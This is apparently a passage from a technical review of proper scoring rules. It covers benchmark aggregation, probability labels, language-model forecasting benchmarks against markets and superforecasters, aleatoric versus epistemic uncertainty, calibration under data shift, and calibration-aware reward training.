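### Averaging over many datasets

Benchmarks often combine results from thousands of datasets, such as the daily sales of thousands of products. One approach is to average each model's rank across the datasets, so that products with large sales don't dominate. *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (Corani, Damato and colleagues, 2026) shows that mean rank can favour a wrong model over the true one.

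The simulation drew 100,000 test sets from a standard normal distribution and compared the true model with one whose standard deviation was 0.85 instead of 1. The table gives the wrong model's mean rank. A mean rank below 1.5 means the wrong model ranked above the true one more often than below it.

| Outcomes per test set | CRPS | Quantile score, level 0.9 | Quantile score, level 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
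| 4 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.09 |
| 28 | 1.69 | 1.62 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.71 | 1.63 |

The true model had the better mean score in all nine comparisons, but the wrong model had the better mean rank in three of them. Its margin in mean rank was widest for the 0.99 quantile with four outcomes.

The wrong model gets the better mean rank because its large losses are rare. The true 0.99 quantile is 2.33, and the wrong model gives 1.98. When an outcome is below both values, the wrong model's loss is 0.0035 lower than the true model's, and when it is above both, the wrong model's loss is 0.35 higher. In 91 percent of the four-outcome test sets, every outcome is below 1.98, so the wrong model has the lower loss. Its large losses in the other sets outweigh these small gains, but ranks don't reflect the size of a loss. Mean rank depends on how often a model has the lower loss, whereas a proper score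 guarantees only that the true model has the lowest average loss.

Corani and colleagues found similar failures with the median score, the share of datasets a model wins, and scores divided by those of a rival model. They recommend dividing each score by a measure of the dataset's scale, such as the average day-to-day change in the training data, then averaging the results. Because this divisor doesn't depend on the test outcomes, it acts as a fixed weight and the average stays proper. The divisor is somewhat arbitrary, but in their tests on real sales data, different divisors led to the same choice of model.

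Larger test sets also reduce the problem. ScoringBench, the benchmark of tabular models discussed earlier, uses mean ranks too, but its rankings should be much less vulnerable because it has up to 600 test rows per split.

### References known as distributions

When the evaluator has several outcomes for the same case, such as repeated simulator runs from the same starting point or several people's labels for the same item, the evaluator can estimate the expected score, the dispersion and the discrepancy. If a simulator's probabilities are available, the evaluator can calculate all three exactly.

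Two independent outcomes per case are enough to estimate dispersion under the Brier score. If a yes-or-no event has probability p, two outcomes differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the fraction of cases where they differ is an unbiased estimate of the average p(1 − p). For the CRPS, the dispersion is half the average distance between two outcomes. For the log score, the dispersion is the entropy, and no fixed number of outcomes gives an unbiased estimate of it.

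Treating the observed share of votes as p overstates the discrepancy on average. Suppose 70 percent of all readers would call a comment sarcastic, and ten of them vote. The share of "sarcastic" votes, p̂, has mean 0.7 and variance 0.21/10 = 0.021. For a model that predicts q = 0.6, the average of (q − p̂)² is then 0.031, about three times the true discrepancy of 0.01. With K votes, subtracting p̂(1 − p̂)/(K − 1) removes this bias. The bias is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

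Many datasets record only the majority label. If 70 percent of annotators choose "sarcastic" and 30 percent don't, the stored label is "sarcastic", and the best probability to report for that comment becomes 1 instead of 0.7.

| Reported probability | Brier score against all the votes | Brier score against the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0 |

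Both columns use the same scoring rule, but keeping only the majority vote changes the reference distribution. With small panels the change is partial. A majority of three randomly drawn annotators votes "sarcastic" with probability 0.784, and a majority of five does so with probability 0.837. The best report therefore depends on the panel size as well as the comment.

Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, simulated a model that reported the exact probability for every input, but set the labels to 1 whenever that probability was at least one half and 0 otherwise. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.115 with both 500 and 10,000 cases. Leznik's alternative compares the average forecast in each bin with the average probability label, and gives this model an error of zero. Leznik also argues that ECE favours overconfident models when the labels are outcomes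 drawn from the true probabilities. This argument is weaker because, by Leznik's own analysis, the correct model's ECE falls to zero with such labels as the sample grows.

The Brier score can use probability labels directly. For a label of 0.7, the penalty for a prediction q is (q − 0.7)², which is lowest at q = 0.7. But the label's accuracy depends on its source. Leznik gives the example of a radiologist who is 70 percent confident that a growth is malignant. Scoring a model against that 70 percent measures its agreement with the radiologist. To measure how well the model predicts cancer, it has to be scored against the biopsy result.

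The reference can change during an evaluation. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares language models with human forecasters, takes some of its questions from prediction markets. According to slides by ForecastBench (2025), it scores forecasts on these questions against the crowd's forecast until the questions resolve, and against the outcome afterwards. Suppose the crowd forecasts 0.5 and the true probability is 0.9. While the question is open, a model that forecasts 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.16 and one that copies the crowd gets none. Once the question resolves, the first model's expected Brier score is 0.09 and the second's is 0.25.

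### Language models on prediction-market questions

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six language models on 3,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The models saw only the question, with no news, search results or market prices. The table covers the roughly 1,500 questions that resolved after June 2025. A forecast that always gave the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored 0.216.

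| Model | Brier score | 95% interval | Improvement on base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.173–0.193 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.176–0.196 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.178–0.201 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.181–0.203 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.200–0.220 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.222–0.246 | −0.018 |

The base rate's Brier score is the uncertainty term from the earlier decomposition, so the last column equals discrimination minus miscalibration. The four Claude models did significantly better than the base rate, by 11 to 15 percent. The larger Qwen model did not differ significantly from the base rate, and the smaller one did worse.

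The intervals for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 overlap, but a paired comparison still separates the two models. On the questions that both answered, Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse, and the 95 percent interval for this difference excluded zero. Pairing helps because much of the variation in each score comes from questions that were hard for both models, and this shared variation cancels from the difference. The larger Qwen model beat the smaller one by 0.024, which was also significant. The difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 was not significant.

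These intervals come from bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws questions at random from the test set and recalculates the difference. Drawing questions individually treats them as independent, so the intervals may be too narrow if many questions depended on the same election or the same fall in cryptocurrency prices.

Li and colleagues say these questions came after the models' training data, but they list training cutoffs after June 2025 for three of the four Claude models. Those models may have seen some of the answers, although the paper says few questions in the Opus comparison fall in this gap.

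Li and colleagues also found that a single model's score varied more between topics than overall scores varied between the Claude models. Some of this variation is noise, since the geopolitics category had only 34 questions. Some of it may be dispersion, which doesn't cancel when the sets of questions differ.

Ye and colleagues compared models with the market price, which is harder to beat than the base rate. Searching news articles published before each forecast date improved the Brier scores of all 12 models, but every model still did worse than the market. The best model scored 0.546 and the market scored 0.498. (These scores are higher than those of Li and colleagues partly because most of the questions had more than two possible answers.) Ye and colleagues had removed events for which the market already gave the correct answer a probability near 1. This selection depends on the outcome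 and drops some of the market's best forecasts, so it probably understates the market's lead.

In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculate that an evaluator needs about 350 resolved questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that an AI system's Brier score is 0.02 better than the market's. Detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes about four times as many.

### Language models against human forecasters

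ForecastBench, described in Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The benchmark releases 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks, half from prediction markets and half generated from sources such as economic statistics. New models aren't tested on the questions that the superforecasters answered, so dispersion doesn't cancel directly. The benchmark instead subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty, which for market questions is the Brier score of the market price. A model that scores 0.14 on questions where the market scored 0.15 therefore ranks above one that scores 0.06 where the market scored 0.05.

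In October 2025, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model scored 0.101, where lower is better. By July 2026, several AI systems had caught up, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. A test of whether it matched the superforecasters' accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur 41 percent of the time if they were equally accurate. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. A high p-value doesn't prove equality, but the institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with a lead for the AI systems.

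The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute planned a new round for the fall of 2026. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, counts only 57 resolved market questions for the superforecasters. Their Brier score was 0.017 better than the market's, and Cassi's was 0.022 better, each with a 95 percent interval of about ±0.017. The 0.005 gap between Cassi and the superforecasters is far smaller than this uncertainty.

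The difficulty adjustment assumes that a forecaster's advantage or disadvantage relative to the market is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus found that this is false for the average entry, which trails the market by the smallest margin on questions where the market forecast is least certain. The pattern is weaker for strong forecasters, and correcting for it changed the superforecasters' score by less than 0.001.

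Forecasters also see the market price from ten days before the deadline, so copying it is a good strategy. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus tested 527 entries and found 442 that did significantly worse than the market. After allowing for the number of tests, none did significantly better. In separate tests, Cassi and the superforecasters both beat the market. Dominus considers these results fair to report because others had singled out both before the analysis.

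ForecastBench publishes its results as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A constant forecast of 0.5 gets 50 and perfect foresight gets 100. They first described the index as strictly proper, but on a single question with forecast q and outcome y it equals 100 × (1 − |q − y|), so it rewards exaggeration, as the linear penalty does. After a reader pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the error and explained that the ranking is unaffected, because a lower average Brier score always gives a higher index.

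The index is a poor measure of progress over time because it adds back the average difficulty of the market questions. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 over four months in 2026, although their forecasts hadn't changed, because newer questions had raised the average difficulty by 37 percent. The adjusted Brier difference from the market doesn't have this problem.

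More recently, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from the forecasting platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). These figures imply a standard error of about 3 points, so the data are compatible with a true lead of up to about 6 points for either side. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human teams on these questions, but individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer ranking of individual people and bots.

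## Can a model's own uncertainty replace evaluation against outside data?

Collecting enough outcomes to grade a model can take years, but the model's own uncertainty is available at once. The usual measure is the generalised entropy of the predictive distribution, H(q), which is the average penalty that q would receive if the outcomes followed q. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, this is q(1 − q), where q is the forecast probability of "yes", so a forecast of 0.9 has an uncertainty of 0.09. The model's actual average penalty can be higher or lower, because the outcomes may not follow q.

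### Uncertainty, performance and dispersion

H(q) depends only on the model, the dispersion H(p) only on the reference distribution, and the expected score S(q;p) on both. The table gives all three under the Brier score for an event with probability 0.7.

| Forecast q | Model's uncertainty H(q) | Expected score S(q;p) | Dispersion H(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
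| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The forecast of 0.9 has by far the lowest uncertainty, yet it ties for the worst expected score. The tangent formula from earlier shows how large the error is:

S(q;p) = H(q) + H′(q)(p − q).

H(q) differs from the expected score in proportion to the forecast's error, whereas the discrepancy shrinks with the square of that error. If a model assigns probability 0.9 to an event whose true probability is 0.89, the discrepancy is 0.0001, but H(q) understates the expected score by 0.008.

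These errors can cancel over many cases, as they do for a calibrated model, but only outcomes can show whether a model is calibrated.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* compares the three quantities for the Gaussian process described earlier, which learned an S-shaped curve from two points, at x = −2 and x = 2. Under squared error, H(q) is the variance of the model's prediction. The values below are calculated from the paper's set-up.

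| Input x | Model's uncertainty | Expected score | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.01 |

At x = 0 the model's mean happens to be exactly right, but its uncertainty is almost 100 times its expected score. At x = 8 the two agree only by luck, because the model's default variance there is 1 and the true curve lies 1 away from the model's default mean. If the curve climbed to 3 somewhere beyond x = 5, the two training points and the model's uncertainty would stay the same, but the expected score there would be 9.01.

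The paper also shows when H(q) is a sensible estimate of S(q;p). Suppose the predictive distribution q is a weighted average of many candidate distributions q_θ, where θ stands for the model's parameters and each candidate is weighted by how plausible it is given the training data. If we treat each candidate in turn as the reference distribution p, the weighted average of the expected scores S(q;q_θ) is S(q;q), which is H(q), because an expected score is linear in the distribution of the outcomes. H(q) is therefore the estimate of S(q;p) with the lowest expected squared error under the model's own weights.

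This argument requires each candidate to be an estimate of p itself. A model trained to imitate radiologists' opinions, for example, does not estimate the distribution of biopsy results. The argument also assumes that squared error is the right penalty, since absolute error would call for the median instead of the mean. Even when both conditions hold, the estimate can be far from p, because there is no guarantee that any candidate is close to it.

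### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers often divide a model's uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for dice) is supposed to come from chance in the outcomes, so more data can't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and should shrink as data accumulate. The usual way to calculate them splits the Shannon entropy of the averaged prediction:

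H(q) = E[H(q_θ)] + E[KL(q_θ‖q)],

where E averages over the candidates and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Researchers call the left-hand side the total uncertainty, the average entropy of the candidates the aleatoric part, and their average divergence from q the epistemic part. In practice the candidates are often an ensemble, a handful of neural networks trained from different random starting points.

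Suppose one forecaster is sure that a coin is fair, while another thinks it either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal odds. Both give heads a probability of 0.5, so both have a total uncertainty of ln 2, or 0.693. This uncertainty is entirely aleatoric for the first forecaster and entirely epistemic for the second, but we can't tell this from the averaged forecast of 0.5. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes the epistemic part as "averaged out".

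The formula is a correct identity, but *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* objects to the names in it. Researchers use "aleatoric" for the average entropy of the candidates, for the dispersion of the training or test data, and for the entropy the model would still have after unlimited data. These quantities can all differ, and the average entropy is at best an estimate of the others.

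To test how well the epistemic term estimates the eventual fall in entropy, the researchers simulated two simple conjugate models, which allow exact Bayesian updating. One learned the bias of a coin that was actually fair, and the other learned the mean and variance of a normal distribution. Each received 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 observations, and the errors were averaged over 50 random seeds. Both models were certain to find the true distribution eventually, so any error came from having too little data. The estimate was often poor with few observations, but the error faded as observations accumulated.

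A version of the coin example that starts by treating every bias as equally likely can be worked out by hand.

| Tosses (heads) | Total | "Aleatoric" | "Epistemic" | Actual fall with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1) | 0.637 | 0.500 | 0.137 | −0.057 |
| 10 (5) | 0.693 | 0.653 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 100 (50) | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.005 | 0 |

After a fair coin lands heads once, the model gives heads a probability of 2/3. The epistemic part of its uncertainty, which more data is supposed to remove, is 0.137. But more data will move the forecast to 0.5 and raise the total entropy by 0.057. The aleatoric part is also too low, at 0.500 compared with the coin's true entropy of 0.693.

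In the simulations, the epistemic term was closer to the information that the next observation would provide about the parameters than to the long-run fall. For the coin after one toss, that information is 0.085, so the estimate of 0.137 is off by 0.05, compared with 0.19 for the long-run fall. This may explain why the term is useful in active learning, where a program chooses which examples people should label next. Results reproduced in the paper show that choosing examples by the epistemic term works better than choosing them by total entropy, even though total entropy was the better guide to the long-run fall.

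The paper proposes replacing the split with the expected reduction in uncertainty after a specified amount of new data. This reduction depends on the loss, the learning method and how the data are collected, and it applies to models that have no candidates to average over. But unless the new data are already available, a model has to simulate them, so in practice the quantity is also an estimate.

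### Building uncertainty measures from scores

Other researchers have kept the distinction and generalised the formula. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, replace Shannon entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the generalised entropy and discrepancy of any proper score:

H(q) = E[H(q_θ)] + E[d(q,q_θ)].

The last term is the average extra penalty for using the averaged forecast when one of the candidates is the truth. Suppose the two members of an ensemble assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to an event, so q = 0.75.

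| Score | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.562 | 0.499 | 0.063 |
| Brier | 0.188 | 0.165 | 0.023 |
| Error rate | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |

Epistemic uncertainty is zero under the error rate because both members favour the same answer, so learning which member is right would not change the decision.

Hofman and colleagues then ask which score suits which task. In selective prediction, a model can abstain on the cases where it is most uncertain. They prove that it is best to abstain first on the cases with the highest expected loss. The model's estimate of that loss is its total uncertainty, computed with the same loss used to evaluate its predictions. An experiment with a random forest on a dataset of forest types supported this result, most clearly when the loss was the error rate. With only two classes, the choice of uncertainty measure makes no difference, because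 all three total measures rank the cases in the same order.

Hofman and colleagues found that the log score worked best for detecting unfamiliar inputs. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten categories, and tested whether epistemic uncertainty was higher for images from other datasets. They measured success by the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one (0.5 is chance). For an ensemble shown photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset, the AUROC was 0.872 with the log score, 0.868 with the Brier score and 0.776 with the error rate. The order reversed in active learning, where the error-rate measure did best on all the datasets they show. They conclude that no single measure is best for every task.

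With an AUROC of 0.87, a threshold that caught 90 percent of the unfamiliar images would also flag about 38 percent of the familiar ones, if the uncertainties of both groups followed normal curves of equal width. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, saw this problem when they gave an ensemble of five networks a mix of CIFAR-10 and house-number images and found both kinds among the most uncertain. They also found that the aleatoric and epistemic terms rose together, although researchers usually treat them as separate signals.

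Kotelevskii and Panov derived similar measures in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) and tested them with ensembles of 20 networks. The table shows some of their AUROCs for detecting unfamiliar images.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Aleatoric measures | Epistemic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | The same, blurred | 0.844 | 0.878 |
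| CIFAR-100 | The same, blurred | 0.714 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.945 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.849 | 0.740 |

The epistemic measures did better when the images were blurred but still belonged to the categories the networks knew. When the images came from another dataset, the aleatoric measures did better in five of six tests, the opposite of what one would expect from the names. Kotelevskii and Panov explain this with the example of a cat-and-dog classifier given a picture of a pigeon. No correct probability of "cat" exists for that picture, so the candidates have nothing to approximate. As expected, the aleatoric measures were better at flagging the networks' mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.810 against 0.744 when some of the CIFAR-10 training labels were wrong.

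Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025) extended the method to numerical predictions in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*, with formulas for ensembles whose members each predict a normal distribution. Under squared error, the aleatoric part is the average predicted variance, and the epistemic part is proportional to the variance of the predicted means. They also tested how the measures respond to known changes in the predictions. Adding 2 to every predicted mean changed none of the measures, as it should. Adding 1 to every predicted variance should have raised the uncertainty, but most of the epistemic measures fell and the rest stayed the same.

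Under the log score, the discrepancy between members' predictions can fall even when their means stay equally far apart. For two normal distributions with the same variance, the discrepancy is the squared gap between their means divided by twice the variance. If the means are 1 apart, doubling the variance from 1 to 2 halves the discrepancy from 0.5 to 0.25, because the same gap matters less to the score when outcomes are noisier.

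Gruber's thesis derives the same kind of measure differently, by generalizing the textbook split of error into bias and variance. Variance is how much predictions change with the training data or the random start, and bias is how far the average prediction is from the target. Gruber extends the split to strictly proper scores, and uses kernel scores for models that produce only samples. The entropy of a kernel score is half the average difference between two samples, so one can estimate a language model's uncertainty by asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers. The thesis reports that its method for language models outperformed the best existing ones. The split also shows that disagreement within an ensemble reflects variance but not any bias the members share. Similarly, the entropy is zero for a language model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

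### What each side can claim

The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about what the terms mean. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, derive most of the competing measures from one formula. They take outcomes from the model's candidates and give p the penalty, which reverses the usual roles. The average penalty is

E[S(p;q_θ)] = E[H(q_θ)] + E[d(q,q_θ)] + d(p,q).

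The first two terms on the right are the aleatoric and epistemic measures, which depend only on the model. The third, which Alamri and colleagues call "grounding", is the gap between the model and reality, and computing it requires p. They also report that Sale and colleagues (2026) defend the aleatoric–epistemic distinction and blame its apparent failures on "particular mathematical frameworks". Even if that is right, a better framework would still need a source of information about p.

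Researchers who build uncertainty measures from scores can fairly claim that the choice of score should depend on the task and that the measures are useful for ranking cases. A hospital deciding which scans a doctor should check first, for example, needs only the order of the uncertainties, which can be right even if every value is too low. But the researchers established this usefulness with labelled test data, on which some measures failed at the task their names suggest. The critics are therefore right that a low uncertainty is no evidence of a good expected score until someone has compared the two on outcomes of the relevant kind.

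Adding ensemble members would not remove the need for outside data. Aldomà and colleagues point out that, under the log score, the epistemic term for M equally weighted members can never exceed ln M, which is 1.61 for five members. A larger ensemble raises this limit, but its members can still be confidently wrong together. Aldomà and colleagues propose also modelling the distribution of the inputs, so that a system can detect that a picture of a pigeon is unlike anything in its training data. That would help with unfamiliar inputs, but not with familiar-looking inputs whose outcomes have changed.

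### Scoring several outcomes together

Outcomes can test some of what the epistemic term is meant to capture if forecasters predict several outcomes jointly. The two forecasters with different beliefs about the coin get the same score on a single toss, whichever way it lands. On two tosses of the same coin, the forecaster who is sure it is fair gives each of the four possible sequences a probability of 1/4. The one who thinks it always lands the same way gives 1/2 to two heads, 1/2 to two tails and 0 to each mixed sequence.

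| Expected Brier score for two tosses | Sure the coin is fair | Sure it always lands the same way |
|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| The coin always lands heads | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The Brier score here sums the squared errors over the four sequences. The difference is larger under the log score. The second forecaster's expected penalty is infinite if the coin is fair. If the coin always lands heads, the penalty is 0.693, compared with 1.386 for the first forecaster.

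The probability of two heads is the probability of heads on the first toss times the probability of heads on the second given the first, so the log score for the pair is the score for the first toss plus the score for an updated forecast of the second. After seeing heads, the first forecaster still gives heads a probability of 0.5, while the second gives it a probability of 1. The joint score therefore also measures how a forecaster would learn from the first outcome, which depends on how much of the uncertainty is epistemic.

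Two forecasters can agree on the probability of each outcome but disagree about how the outcomes are related, and this can matter a great deal to decisions. In an example from *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021), two forecasters both give tails a probability of 1/3 on each toss, but one thinks the tosses are independent and the other thinks the coin always lands the same way. The first gives ten tails in a row a probability of about 1 in 59,000, and the second gives it 1 in 3. An insurer with ten similar policies would want to know which forecaster is right, because the answer affects the chance of claims on all ten.

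Joint scoring works only if the outcomes in a group share an unknown cause, as two tosses of one coin do. A test set with one toss from each of a thousand unrelated coins would not distinguish between the forecasters.

### When the data change

Outside data are a good test of a model only under conditions like those the data came from. In the influential paper *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when conditions change. They trained classifiers on images, text and online advertisements, then altered the test data by increasing amounts. For the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, they used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities each.

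Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling, the one-number correction described earlier, gave well-calibrated probabilities on unaltered images but much worse ones on heavily distorted images. On the advertising data with some inputs randomly scrambled, it gave a worse Brier score than no correction. Ensembles performed best overall, although another method did best on a simple dataset of handwritten digits. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble.

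A correction does not account for changes absent from the data used to fit it. Suppose a classifier assigns its top answer a probability of 0.99 but is right 80 percent of the time, so temperature scaling lowers the 0.99 to 0.8. If blurring the images reduces the classifier's accuracy to 50 percent but it still outputs 0.99, the corrected probability is still 0.8.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image model designs with three older ones. The recent models were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs, whereas earlier networks had typically been overconfident. One recent model, ConvNeXt, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, which temperature scaling cut to 0.016. On a newly collected version of the test set, the ECE of the uncorrected recent models fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

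Hekler and colleagues explain that a change in the data tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly offsets the recent models' underconfidence. Recalibrating on familiar data removes that underconfidence, so it can no longer offset the rise. Temperature scaling raised the ECE of another recent model, EVA, by 0.034 on the most severe distortions. The results did not hold on four sets of medical images, where convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whether the designs were old or new.

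The broadest recent comparison used naturally occurring changes in data, such as a new hospital scanner or a different way of staining tissue. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks and measured both ECE and the Brier score. Models fine-tuned from large pre-trained ones were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and changed data. Ensembles still helped, as in 2019, and worked best on changed data when each member was recalibrated before averaging.

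For single models, adding unrelated pictures of textures to the recalibration data, about a tenth as many as the ordinary images, improved calibration on the changed data in every task. With this addition, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed for changed data. But the textures often worsened calibration on familiar images, and they often did harm when used with ensembles.

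Recalibrating a model only on clean data still fails in the newest tests. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) evaluated large pre-trained models on satellite images with artificial cloud added. At a moderate level of cloud, one model had an expected calibration error of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it. Ensembles only partly reduced the error.

Neither the size nor the direction of the error can be predicted from the model alone, so someone who moves a model to a new setting needs some outcomes from there. Comparing the average of H(q) with the average score may reveal severe overconfidence after only a few outcomes. In the opening example, a model that gives 0.9 to events with probability 0.7 has an uncertainty H(q) of 0.09 and an expected Brier score of 0.25. About 21 independent outcomes are enough to make that gap of 0.16 twice its standard error, while telling the 0.9 model from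 the 0.6 model took 340. The check can't detect errors in forecasts of 0.5, because their Brier score is 0.25 whatever happens.

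## What happens when a model is trained on a proper score?

A scoring rule can do more than grade a finished model. Developers can also adjust a model's parameters until its average penalty on the training data is as low as possible. If q_θ is the predictive distribution with parameters θ, and the data are y₁, …, yₙ, the minimum-score estimate is the value of θ that minimises

Σ S(q_θ,yᵢ).

With the log score, the sum of the scores over independent observations is minus the logarithm of the probability (or density) that the model gives to the whole set. Minimising this sum is maximum likelihood estimation, the standard way of fitting statistical models.

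### Minimum-score estimation

As the data accumulate, the average penalty approaches S(q_θ;p) = H(p) + d(q_θ,p). The dispersion H(p) doesn't depend on θ, so the estimate approaches the member of the model family with the smallest discrepancy from p. *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference* (Dawid, Musio and Ventura, 2014) proves this under standard regularity conditions. If the family contains p, the smallest discrepancy is zero and the estimate converges to p under any strictly proper score.

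If the family does not contain p, the best model in the family depends on the score. Suppose 90 percent of an instrument's readings follow a normal distribution centred on 0, and the other 10 percent follow one centred on 10, both with standard deviation 1. A developer fits a single normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and unknown mean θ. The best θ is 1, the average reading, under the log score, but almost exactly 0 under the quadratic score for densities.

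The difference comes from how each score treats a reading of 10. Moving θ from 0 to 1 raises the log density at 10 from −50.9 to −41.4, but the quadratic score uses the density itself, which is practically zero for both values of θ. Dawid and Musio show that a single outlier typically has unlimited influence on a maximum-likelihood estimate but only limited influence on an estimate from a Brier-type score. This is an advantage if the readings near 10 are faults. But if every reading follows the same normal distribution, the quadratic score needs about 54 percent more data than maximum likelihood to estimate θ equally precisely.

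The sea-level pressure forecasts described earlier are a real example, since the log score favoured a much wider spread than the CRPS did.

### Rewards for right answers

Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. The model generates several responses to each question, a program gives each response a reward, and an update makes the responses with above-average rewards more probable. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

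*SanSi* (2026) explains why this reward does not train probabilities, using a model that picks from a fixed list of options. If the model picks each option a with probability q(a), its expected reward is the probability of the correct option, q(y). Maximising q(y) is the same as minimising the linear penalty 1 − q(y), which favours certainty. The remedy is to subtract from the reward the probability q(a) that the model gave to its pick. The average update is then

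Σ [1{a = y} − q(a)] ∇q(a), summed over all options a,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. This is the direction in which half the Brier score falls fastest.

If the correct option is known, reinforcement learning is unnecessary. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) minimises a proper score directly, which has the same optimum as reinforcement learning but avoids the noise from sampling options. Reinforcement learning suits cases where the developer learns only whether the chosen option was right. In three runs of each method, *SanSi* found about the same accuracy (72 percent) for reinforcement learning and ordinary supervised training. Average expected calibration error (ECE) was somewhat lower with reinforcement learning, at 0.076 against 0.093.

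### Correctness minus the Brier penalty

A model that writes its answers in free text can't list a probability for every possible answer. It can, however, give one answer and a confidence q that the answer is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with a method they call RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

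R = y − (q − y)².

At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. If the answer is right with probability a, the expected Brier penalty is (q − a)² + a(1 − a), so the expected reward is

a − (q − a)² − a(1 − a) = a² − (q − a)².

For any given answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by setting its confidence q equal to a, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then a², so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

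*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) interprets the same reward in terms of a user's decision to accept or reject an answer. Suppose the user accepts the answer only if the confidence q is at least t, gaining y − t by accepting and nothing by rejecting. Averaged over all thresholds t from 0 to 1, the gain is qy − q²/2, which is half of R.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the answer would often be uncertain. The table shows the results on HotpotQA alongside the average ECE on six other datasets.

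| Training | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

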